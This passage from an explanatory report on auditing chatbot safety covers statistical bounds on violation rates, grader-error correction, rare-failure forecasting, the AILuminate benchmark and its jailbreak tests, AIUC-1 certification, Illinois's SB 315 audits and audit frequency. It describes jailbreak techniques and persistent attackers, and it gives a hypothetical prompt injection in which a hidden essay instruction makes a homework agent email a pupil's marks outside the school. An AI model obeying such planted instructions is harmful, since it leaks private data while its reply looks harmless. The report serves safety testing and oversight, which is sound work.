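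Larsen's conclusion is right for finding which prompts a chatbot fails on, but less persuasive for estimating the overall violation rate. If the tester draws prompts at random and sends each once under normal operating conditions, the expected result is the true average rate, because lucky refusals and unlucky failures average out. Miller shows why new prompts are usually more useful than repeats. Repeating a prompt reduces only the randomness in the responses, not the randomness in which prompts the tester drew. In his worked example, even endless repetition removes at most two-thirds of the variance. He also warns against treating repeated answers as separate observations, so 100 prompts sent ten times each still count as a sample of 100.

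Lowering the temperature makes results more consistent, but it changes the system under test. Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise. If pupils use the chatbot at a temperature of 1.0, the test should use 1.0 too.

Repetition matters much more when the question is whether a prompt can ever succeed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most predictable response to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. The larger figures count a request even if only one of its 10,000 responses was harmful, so they are not violation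 rates. The ranking of the models can also change with the number of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more after 1,000 attempts per request.

### Correcting for grader error

A violation rate reflects the grader's mistakes as well as the chatbot's. Larsen found that two AI graders gave the same label 89% of the time. For the same set of Llama 3.1 8B responses, 32% of prompts had inconsistent results with one grader and 27% with the other.

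If the grader's error rates are known, a formula from medical screening can remove the bias. Let s be the share of real violations that the grader catches, and c the share of acceptable responses that it correctly passes. For a true violation rate v, the grader will on average report a rate r:

r = s × v + (1 − c) × (1 − v)

The first term counts violations that the grader catches and the second counts false alarms. Rearranging gives the corrected rate:

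v = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The homework chatbot's 3% could therefore reflect different actual violation rates. If the grader never raises a false alarm but misses 40% of violations, the corrected rate is 5%. If the grader catches every violation but wrongly flags 3% of acceptable responses, the corrected rate is zero. A test with no flagged violations also needs correcting. When a grader catches only 80% of violations, the tester needs 74 prompts with no flagged violations to support "below 5%", compared with 59 for a perfect grader.

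To find s and c, people have to label a separate calibration set of responses and compare their labels with the grader's. This adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that covers both the test and the calibration. In the notation used here, with n test prompts, a calibration set of a violations and b acceptable responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

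[r(1 − r)/n + v² × s(1 − s)/a + (1 − v)² × c(1 − c)/b] / (s + c − 1)²

When violations are rare, v² is tiny and (1 − v)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about false alarms matters much more than uncertainty about missed violations. Suppose people check 200 acceptable responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged two. The estimated false-alarm rate is 1%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. With 10,000 test prompts, the standard error of a 3% violation rate is only about 0.2 points, so sending more prompts would barely improve accuracy. The tester would do better to have people label more responses.

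Graders can also be more accurate on one model than on another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for several models without justification. It recommends that testers state whether a score is raw or corrected, how they calibrated the grader and which kinds of randomness the interval includes. When two models have nearly equal scores, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. AILuminate, the full version of the MLCommons benchmark mentioned earlier, uses a group of AI graders. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists uncertainty about the graders' verdicts among the benchmark's limitations.

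### Which prompts the bound describes

Miller's formulas assume that the questions are a random sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. For a prompt bank, that population is hard to define. If a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a bank of 2,000, the result applies to the bank. It may not apply to all the self-harm prompts people might write, because that depends on how the bank's prompts were chosen. If a company chose to write easy prompts, no formula can correct the result.

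When Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them, the probability of a harmful response sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the most harmful rewording. A prompt bank that contained only the original would have made Phi-4 look almost perfectly safe on this request. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) treats the failure probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together.

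To estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use, a company needs a sample of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, which takes the opening parts of past conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next response, and checks that response for misbehaviour. The company can state the expected rates before release and compare them with what happens afterwards, so its safety claim can be shown to be wrong. An outside auditor without access to private conversations could start from public collections of chats, though these are not fully representative. Systems that use tools are harder to simulate because the tester may have to reconstruct files or websites as they were at the time.

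This approach is poor at measuring rare problems. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned self-harm, a tester would need about 590,000 conversations to find 59 relevant ones. Testers use adversarial prompt banks partly to avoid needing so many conversations, but the results don't describe ordinary use. A careful scheme would probably require both kinds of test, with separate results for each.

### Persistent attackers

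Even a perfect random sample of attacks would not show how well the chatbot resists a determined attacker. The upper confidence bound limits the average success rate over a population of prompts. A bound of 0.3% is compatible with one prompt in a thousand working every time. An attacker needs to find only one such prompt and can then reuse it or share it.

Attackers can also keep trying, and their success rate generally rises with the number of attempts, because each response is partly random and some wordings are more likely to work than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows that testers can often predict the success rate after many attempts from far fewer, and that the predictions improve as the testing budget grows. A scheme can therefore report a result for a given number of attempts, which is more informative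 than a rate for single attempts, although the result covers only the attack method that the tester used.

It is even harder for a fixed set of prompts to account for an attacker who abandons what fails and develops what almost worked. AILuminate, for instance, sends single prompts and leaves out harms that emerge over a longer conversation. A fixed set also can't include new techniques that may appear after the test. For persistent attackers, a scheme therefore needs open-ended red teaming and a measure of effort such as the one Rehse and colleagues propose.

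### Forecasting failures too rare to see

For a service with millions of users, even a very low failure rate can mean many failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million prompts without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models at nearly this scale on school maths problems. For models that made no errors on one million problems, it reports an upper bound of 0.00053%. It apparently used a stricter confidence level than 95%, at which the formula for tests without failures gives 0.0003%. Few compliance schemes could afford this much testing for every risk category, particularly if people had to grade the responses.

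Several recent methods try to estimate how often rare failures occur from much smaller tests. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses far more often, then weight each response to correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an auditor who can only send prompts can't use it. The researchers tested it on relatively small open models and single exchanges.

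Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackle a different problem: predicting the most dangerous prompt among many thousands from a test of a few hundred. Their method has three steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model will produce the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each one to a score, −log(−log p).
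3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is among the test prompts, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared them with the rest. The forecasts came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases when they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, and in 72% of cases across all settings. An underestimate gives false reassurance, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

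Most of these trials measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full responses per prompt and looked for a telltale keyword. In that trial, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most dangerous prompt would work more than half the time. The forecasts assume that prompts after release resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt.

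The method used by Eshra and colleagues requires only sending prompts and reading responses. They define an artificial population of prompts with the help of a second language model, then estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly bad response, one in ten of those produces a worse one, and one in ten of those produces the failure in question, the overall probability is one in 1,000, but the tester never has to find anything rarer than one in ten. In tests on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. The failures tested were excessively long responses and endless repetition, not dangerous advice. The estimates also varied substantially with the choice of prompt population, and the researchers caution that they do not represent rates in real use.

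A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten is valuable to a company deciding whether to release a model, especially if the ordinary test found no failures. But it is too coarse to determine whether a chatbot's failure rate is below a 1% threshold.

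## Which prompts to use: categories, secrecy and grading

A rule that requires 50 prompts per category doesn't determine the total number of prompts until someone defines the categories. If each of 12 kinds of harm is one category, the rule requires 600 prompts. If every combination of those 12 harms, ten types of attack and four languages is a separate category, there are 480 categories and the same rule requires 24,000 prompts.

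The difference matters when a chatbot has one narrow weakness, such as giving self-harm advice when a pupil asks in Hindi and presents the request as a story. If the 600 prompts were spread evenly over all the combinations, about one would test for this weakness, compared with 50 of the 24,000.

The larger number is also easy to inflate. A company could write 600 prompts and put each into ten attack templates and four languages, which again makes 24,000. In their paper on MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues call this "adversarial prompt bulking" and list it among the ways a benchmark can go wrong. One remedy they list is to report the number of original prompts and templates, which a compliance scheme could also require.

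### Where one category ends and the next begins

Published lists of harms differ in length and content. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses six categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. AILuminate has 12 and China's standard has 31. A rule of 1,000 prompts per category would require 6,000, 12,000 or 31,000 prompts, depending on the list, and with the *HELM Safety* list it would not guarantee any prompts about self-harm.

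A category can also be too broad to interpret. AILuminate's self-harm category covers suicide, self-injury and disordered eating, so the homework chatbot could do well in the category overall while handling eating disorders badly. Its "specialized advice" category combines elections, finance, health and law. A response there passes if it refuses or includes a disclaimer, and graders are told not to judge whether the advice is accurate, so wrong medical advice can pass if the chatbot adds that the user should see a doctor.

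Each failure is counted under the prompt's category, whatever the response contains. If a prompt meant to draw out defamation instead produces instructions for fraud, the failure counts against defamation. A low violation rate for fraud prompts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model rarely gives instructions for fraud.

Categories of attack are even less settled. *Guarding the Guardrails*, one of several competing taxonomies, sorts jailbreaks into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes a new version of the company's taxonomy that merges two formerly separate categories, jailbreaks and prompt injection (planting instructions in a system's input). If a rule had required 50 prompts for each of Cisco's categories, the merger would have cut the number required for these attacks from 100 to 50 without any change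 to the rule.

Dividing a prompt bank by language as well as by subject can leave few prompts in each group, even when the bank is large. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) describes a public set of 4,216 tests in eight African languages. Only 3.2% of the tests are in Akan, and 7.7% of all tests concern unsafe medical advice. If the subjects are spread evenly across the languages, the set has about ten tests of unsafe medical advice in Akan.

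### How AILuminate's prompts were made

AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons says AILuminate's prompt bank has over 24,000 prompts per language, half for practice and half for the official test. Each half has 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 categories, so an official test uses 12,000 prompts.

Three outside suppliers, chosen from more than 25 candidates, each wrote roughly a third of the prompts. The prompts had to be new. Suppliers could write variants of an original prompt as long as they weren't essentially the same, but had to hand over the templates. They also had to record whether a language model had written or translated any part of a prompt.

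The prompts in each category represent two imagined users. The "naive" user asks directly for something harmful. The "knowledgeable" user adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be an AI-safety researcher. Neither is an expert who studies the chatbot's responses and adapts. That omission could matter, because in a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised its prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% by revising them in fewer than five steps.

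MLCommons analysed the prompts for variety, realism and coverage. Fifteen volunteers also checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, or at most 750 prompts across four languages. That is a small sample of a bank this size, but it would probably have exposed a supplier whose prompts were mostly bad.

Suppliers of the non-English prompts could combine machine translation with human revision, which raises a further problem. MLCommons asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts in each of two categories with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists. The project was a response to the main suppliers' reliance on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. In February 2025 MLCommons added French and promised Chinese and Hindi for later that year, according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French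 Language Capabilities*. MLCommons' overview of the benchmark still lists both as in development.

### Why hide the prompts, and what it costs

A company that knows the test questions can train its model to refuse those questions and little else, which lowers the model's violation rate without making it safer. Max Fenkell of the AI company Scale made this argument in October 2026, when Scale released DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test developed with a US government centre. He told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale has an interest in the argument because it builds tests like DualChem, but the problem is well known in machine learning.

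Public tests also become less useful over time. Stanford AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page marks that benchmark as saturated, which generally means that models' scores are too close together for the test to distinguish between them. This can happen because models were trained on the questions or because they really improved, and with a public test it is hard to tell which.

Anyone can download 1,200 of AILuminate's 24,000 prompts, which is only 10% of the practice set. The other 10,800 practice prompts are available on request, and the 12,000 official prompts are confidential. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so the public prompts should be a fair sample of the official ones. An outsider who finds that a tenth of the public prompts are badly written can reasonably expect the same of the official set.

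The outsider still has to trust that the draw was fair, and can't find out whether a particular failure came from a faulty prompt. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, for instance, is a method for auditing benchmarks prompt by prompt, so it is of limited use to people who can't see the prompts or the results for each one. Drawing both sets from one pool also means that variants of the same original prompt could end up in both, and a company that trained on the practice set would then also be preparing for the official one.

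Hidden prompts don't stay hidden for long if the tested model runs on its developer's servers, because running the test sends them to the developer. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a threat to the MLCommons benchmark. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts it can rotate into the official set, and compares results on old and new prompts because a model that does much better on the old ones may have learned them. But according to the paper's appendix, MLCommons had not adopted two other defences: searching the internet for leaked prompts, and planting marked items that would reveal whether a model had trained on them.

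The hidden set also becomes outdated as users and attackers change their methods. Replacing prompts keeps it current but makes violation rates harder to compare from year to year. MLCommons requires companies to state that results from withdrawn versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making".

For a compliance scheme, hidden prompts are worth these costs, since companies have a strong incentive to train for a test they must pass. The scheme could reduce the costs by letting independent reviewers read the hidden set in confidence and by publishing each batch of prompts when it retires them. Outsiders could then judge the quality of past tests without weakening the current one. (Hiding the date of a test is a separate choice.)

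### A panel of graders

AILuminate uses several AI models as graders because people can't read 12,000 responses for every system quickly and consistently. Some are open safety models that MLCommons trained further on human judgements. Others are general-purpose language models given instructions for the task. Three people labelled each response in the training data, and the majority decided its label.

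Each grader assigns probabilities to "safe" and "unsafe". MLCommons measures the grader's uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

A grader that gives one verdict a 90% probability has an entropy, or uncertainty, of 0.33 (using natural logarithms), and one that is evenly split has 0.69, the maximum for two options. MLCommons can adjust how the system treats uncertain verdicts. A cautious setting might count a doubtful "safe" as a violation, which would catch more real violations but raise more false alarms. Another rule combines the verdicts into one label, and people check a sample.

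MLCommons keeps secret which models grade the responses and how it combines their grades. If a company knew both, it could install the same graders as a filter in its chatbot and block exactly the responses that the test would count against it, while still letting through the harmful ones that the graders miss.

The AILuminate paper's main text says that this panel has a high rate of false alarms, as a tradeoff for missing few violations, and that grader error is the largest observed source of uncertainty. But its appendix says the graders reliably achieve a low rate of false alarms. The paper gives no numerical error rates for the panel, so readers can't tell which description is right.

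Majority labels from ordinary annotators may also be wrong in specialised categories. MLCommons commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to review responses about self-harm because experts may notice dangers that other annotators miss. For the homework chatbot, this kind of expert review could matter more than another thousand prompts.

### Five grades and the systems that received them

AILuminate converts each system's violation rate into a grade, both overall and for every category. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold:

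| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

To set the reference rate, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, which others can download and run, and uses the worse of their two rates. At least two such models therefore always get Good or better.

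MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems tested in English. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 MoE Instruct received Very Good, and no system received Excellent. In a shorter MLCommons list with the same title, Mistral Large with output moderation received Very Good, while Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini received Good. Gemma's grade is one step lower in the shorter list, so buyers should only compare grades from the same list.

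These models are from 2024, so their grades can't be used to judge the systems on sale in late 2026. The shorter list also leaves out three eligible models, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

### Measuring the drop under attack

A separate jailbreak benchmark measures how much worse a system does when the same requests arrive in disguise. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5, a draft released in October 2025. It starts with the 1,200 public AILuminate prompts and works as follows:

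1. Send each prompt unchanged and calculate the share of acceptable responses.
2. Apply every attack technique to every prompt, for instance by framing the request as a film scene or putting it in code.
3. Send the altered prompts and calculate the share again, using the same grader.
4. Subtract the second share from the first to get the "Resilience Gap".

Under attack, the average share of acceptable responses across 39 text systems fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Thirty-five systems received a lower grade, with six of them dropping two grades, and none did better than Good. In a smaller trial with text and images, which used five systems and only two attack techniques, the average fell from 83.3% to 58.0%.

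The gap can mislead readers who don't also see the two scores behind it, because a chatbot that failed every prompt in both rounds would have a gap of zero. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of acceptable responses under attack, 52.9%. Its gap was small because the systems already did badly on the undisguised prompts.

The choice of attacks also strongly affects the scores. All but one of the techniques cut at least one system's score by more than 30 points, but the weakest had a negligible effect overall. Every technique has equal weight, so adding weak ones makes all the systems look more resistant. The draft leaves out attacks that use repeated computation to find the most effective wording.

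This benchmark's most serious weakness is its grader, a single AI model. Goel and colleagues tested it on 921 labelled items that they had altered with the attack techniques. It missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses. One alternative grader wrongly flagged only 1.3% of acceptable responses but missed 84.8% of violations. MLCommons itself says the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

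Applying the standard correction for grader error to these figures shows how uncertain the gap is. The correction lowers the observed violation rate under attack from 39.9% to about 19%. It also lowers the ordinary rate from 20.1% to minus 18%, which is impossible, so the grader must raise fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts than it did on the attacked test items. If it made no errors on ordinary prompts, the true violation rate would be about 20% without attacks and 19% with them, and the average gap would disappear.

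That is an extreme assumption, and the attacks probably work. Most techniques greatly lowered one system's score while slightly raising another's, and a shared grader's errors can't easily explain such large differences. But the 20-point figure could be far off, and the benchmark needs separate grader error rates for ordinary and attacked prompts.

Goel and colleagues planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. In February 2026 MLCommons described version 0.7, which focuses on classifying attacks. The earlier draft let an attack belong to several classes, but MLCommons (2026) now requires each attack to be put in exactly one, based on how it manipulates the model. This makes counts per attack type reproducible, but graders must still choose a single class for a prompt that combines role-play with a foreign language. The published scores discussed here come from version 0.5, which tested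 only open-weight models and didn't name them, so a buyer can't use the scores to choose a product.

### Relative grades or fixed thresholds

The jailbreak results show how lenient a relative grade can be. The band limits in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply a reference violation rate of about 15.4%, so a system can be graded Good with any rate between 7.7% and 23.1%. A school that saw "Good" on a certificate would probably not expect the system to fail one test in five.

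A system's relative grade can also change even if the system doesn't. Suppose the reference rate is 4% this year, so the homework chatbot, at 3%, is graded Good. If better small models bring the reference rate down to 1% next year, the same chatbot would be graded Poor. It would pass in both years under a fixed threshold of 5%.

The relative method raises the standard as the technology improves, without a committee having to agree on a new number. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that false alarms affect the reference models too, which substantially reduces their effect on grades. The protection is only partial, because false alarms still move every system's ratio closer to 1. Suppose a chatbot has a true violation rate of 1% and the reference model has a rate of 4%. A perfect grader gives a ratio of 0.25, which is Very Good. If the grader catches every violation but wrongly flags 5% of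 acceptable responses, the observed rates are about 6% and 8.8%, and the ratio of 0.68 is only Good.

Grader error affects fixed thresholds more directly. With the same grader, a perfectly safe chatbot would have an observed violation rate of 5%, so it could never be rated Excellent.

A fixed threshold for each category is still the better basis for a legal pass or fail, provided that the scheme corrects for grader error and reviews the threshold regularly. Companies then know in advance what they must achieve, and a weak industry doesn't lower the standard. A relative grade also helps buyers compare products. MLCommons warns that a good grade means only that a system appears no riskier than its reference models within the tested scope.

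Other fixed measures are possible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, recommends manually reviewing any model whose attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between test regimes.

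### What single prompts miss in agents

AILuminate sends one message and grades one text response. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, can do harm without writing anything objectionable. Suppose the homework chatbot can now read uploaded essays and email parents. A pupil uploads an essay containing a hidden instruction to send another pupil's marks to an outside address. The chatbot replies with polite comments on the essay and also sends the email. A grader that reads only the reply would pass the chatbot.

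OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software-security community, recommends testing each route by which outside text can reach an agent, including documents and tool output. It also recommends sending forged commands directly to the tools, because a restriction written only in the model's instructions won't stop an attacker who bypasses the model. The guidance recommends testing long conversations separately and reporting each attack's success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

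The number of prompts is a poor measure of such a test. Fifty prompts about marks, all typed into the chat window, would not test the essay reader. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* says that a group there is working on a standard for agents, but a scheme that starts before such a standard exists will have gaps.

OWASP AI Exchange therefore advises testers to set minimum coverage in advance, including which parts of the system they will test, how thoroughly, and with how many prompts. It also advises them to report every untested category of threat as a finding. The homework chatbot's certificate would then state that the test used single messages in English and did not cover long conversations, uploaded essays or the email tool.

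## How often a system should be audited

An audit result applies only to the version of the system that the auditor examined. If a school reads a homework chatbot's March certificate in July, its pupils may already be using a different version. A scheme can address this by requiring audits more often or by requiring a new test whenever the system changes, and current schemes combine these two approaches very differently.

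### AIUC-1: outside tests every three months

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC attached the standard's July 2026 requirements to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its consultation response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

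Five of the requirements oblige a company to appoint expert third parties to test its agent at least every three months. They cover harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's intended scope, other high-risk outputs the company has listed, hallucinations (invented facts presented as true) and the agent's use of tools. A sixth requires testing for attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injection at least quarterly. Self-harm advice from the homework chatbot would most naturally fall under harmful outputs, which include "high-risk advice".

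An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, and the company needs a technical test at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from a seller of customer-service agents. Outside auditors assess the company's controls for the annual audit, and AIUC reviews their material and issues the certificate. AIUC also runs the recurring technical tests itself, so it is normally the "expert third party" that tests the agent each quarter.

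The requirements set no minimum number of prompts, either in total or per category, and no pass threshold. AIUC keeps the more detailed list of evidence in a separate online registry. The published numbers come from other firms. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, advertises "thousands of adversarial scenarios", and Sensiba, an auditor with provisional accreditation, also mentions thousands of prompts. The security vendor Mindgard puts the number at over 5,000 in *AIUC-1 Explained*. An anonymous wiki page, *AIUC-1*, quotes the software company UiPath as announcing that its certification involved more than 2,000. Both figures could be right if the number varies by agent, but neither comes with a breakdown by category.

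If a tester divided 5,000 scenarios evenly among the six tests, each test would get about 833. Dividing those among the six kinds of harmful output the standard names would leave only about 139 per kind in each test. If all 139 responses were acceptable, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate would be 2.1%. With 2,000 scenarios in total, each kind would get about 55 per test, and the bound would be 5.3%. Both calculations assume that the scenarios are independent, which variants of the same real incident would not be.

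### One company as author, tester and insurer

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He also compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

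AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to certify carefully, because it would lose money if agents it had certified went on to cause losses. The argument is reasonable, and an ordinary auditor has no comparable stake in being right. But it applies only to harms that lead to a claim involving an agent AIUC insures, and only to the extent that AIUC bears the loss itself. A pupil who receives dangerous advice may never make a claim. AIUC also collects certification fees before any losses occur, which matters for a young company that needs customers.

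According to Schellman, AIUC also helps companies prepare by looking for gaps in their safeguards and helping to close them. That probably makes the agent safer, but it means the later test is partly a test of AIUC's own advice. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a small number of assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". The founders' incentive argument would be easier to believe if an independent laboratory repeated a sample of the tests.

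Zeltser also objects that the seller picks its own auditor and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, which may be almost a year old.

### Illinois: an annual audit of the company

Illinois has chosen a longer interval for auditing a developer's conduct, which changes more slowly than a model does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

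A developer qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Act covers catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act therefore doesn't cover the homework chatbot's self-harm advice.

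The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new model. The developer writes the framework and sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Act does not require the auditor to send the model any prompts. If the developer promises adversarial testing in the framework, the auditor would check whether the developer did it.

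The Act sets stricter conditions on the auditor than AIUC-1 does. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. An auditor that also insured the developer might break the first rule, although the Act doesn't define "financial interest".

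The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the Act's requirements, assess internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

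Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must also describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information. A developer that fails to have an audit can be penalized up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

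An annual requirement could also allow long gaps between audits. The Act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the finished report. If a court read "annually" as once per calendar year, a developer could hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029. A limit on the time between reports would prevent this.

The Act also sets shorter deadlines for developers' own disclosures, but the events that require these disclosures do not trigger an early audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a report on each new or "substantially modified" frontier model no later than its release. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

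### Duties without an interval

Most related rules set no audit interval. Neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a similar audit requirement, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of who may audit AI systems, but the registry does not govern how often they do so.

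The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to setting a timetable. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. They also agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless it is similar in safety to one they have already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. This outside testing is part of assessing a model, so its timing depends more on when there is a new model than on a fixed schedule.

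In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers external auditors, among other controls, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It probably can't replace the audits that Illinois requires under SB 315. Developers can comply with SB 315 through a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315.

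### How long a result stays current

A simple model shows how much these intervals matter. Suppose that material changes, meaning changes big enough to make the last result unreliable, arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that no such change has happened t years after a test is e^(−λt). If the auditor tests every T years and each test is instant, the average share of the time during which the latest result still describes the current system is:

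(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With four material changes a year, the share is 25% under annual tests, 63% under quarterly tests and 85% under monthly tests. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of change:

| Material changes per year | Annual tests | Six-monthly tests | Quarterly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 63% | 79% | 92% |
| 4 | 25% | 43% | 63% | 85% |
| 6 | 17% | 32% | 52% | 79% |
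| 12 | 8% | 17% | 32% | 63% |

Each extra test helps less than the one before. If the system changes four times a year, testing four times a year instead of once adds 38 percentage points to the share of time the result is current, and going from four tests to twelve adds another 22. To keep the result current 90% of the time, the auditor would have to test about every 20 days, or about every nine days for 95%.

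Recent releases suggest that four changes a year is realistic for a leading developer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. If an auditor had tested Opus 5 on its release day and returned three months later, the result would have described the newest Opus model for 60 of the 92 days, or 65%. That is close to the 63% in the table, but one gap between releases can't confirm the model behind the table. At this pace, Anthropic would make about six releases a year, and an annual audit result would be current about 17% of the time.

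A product built on such a model can change faster or slower than the model. The homework company might stay on an old version for a year, in which case the old result still applies. Or it might rewrite its instructions to the chatbot every week and adjust its filters in between. Counting named releases misses these smaller changes.

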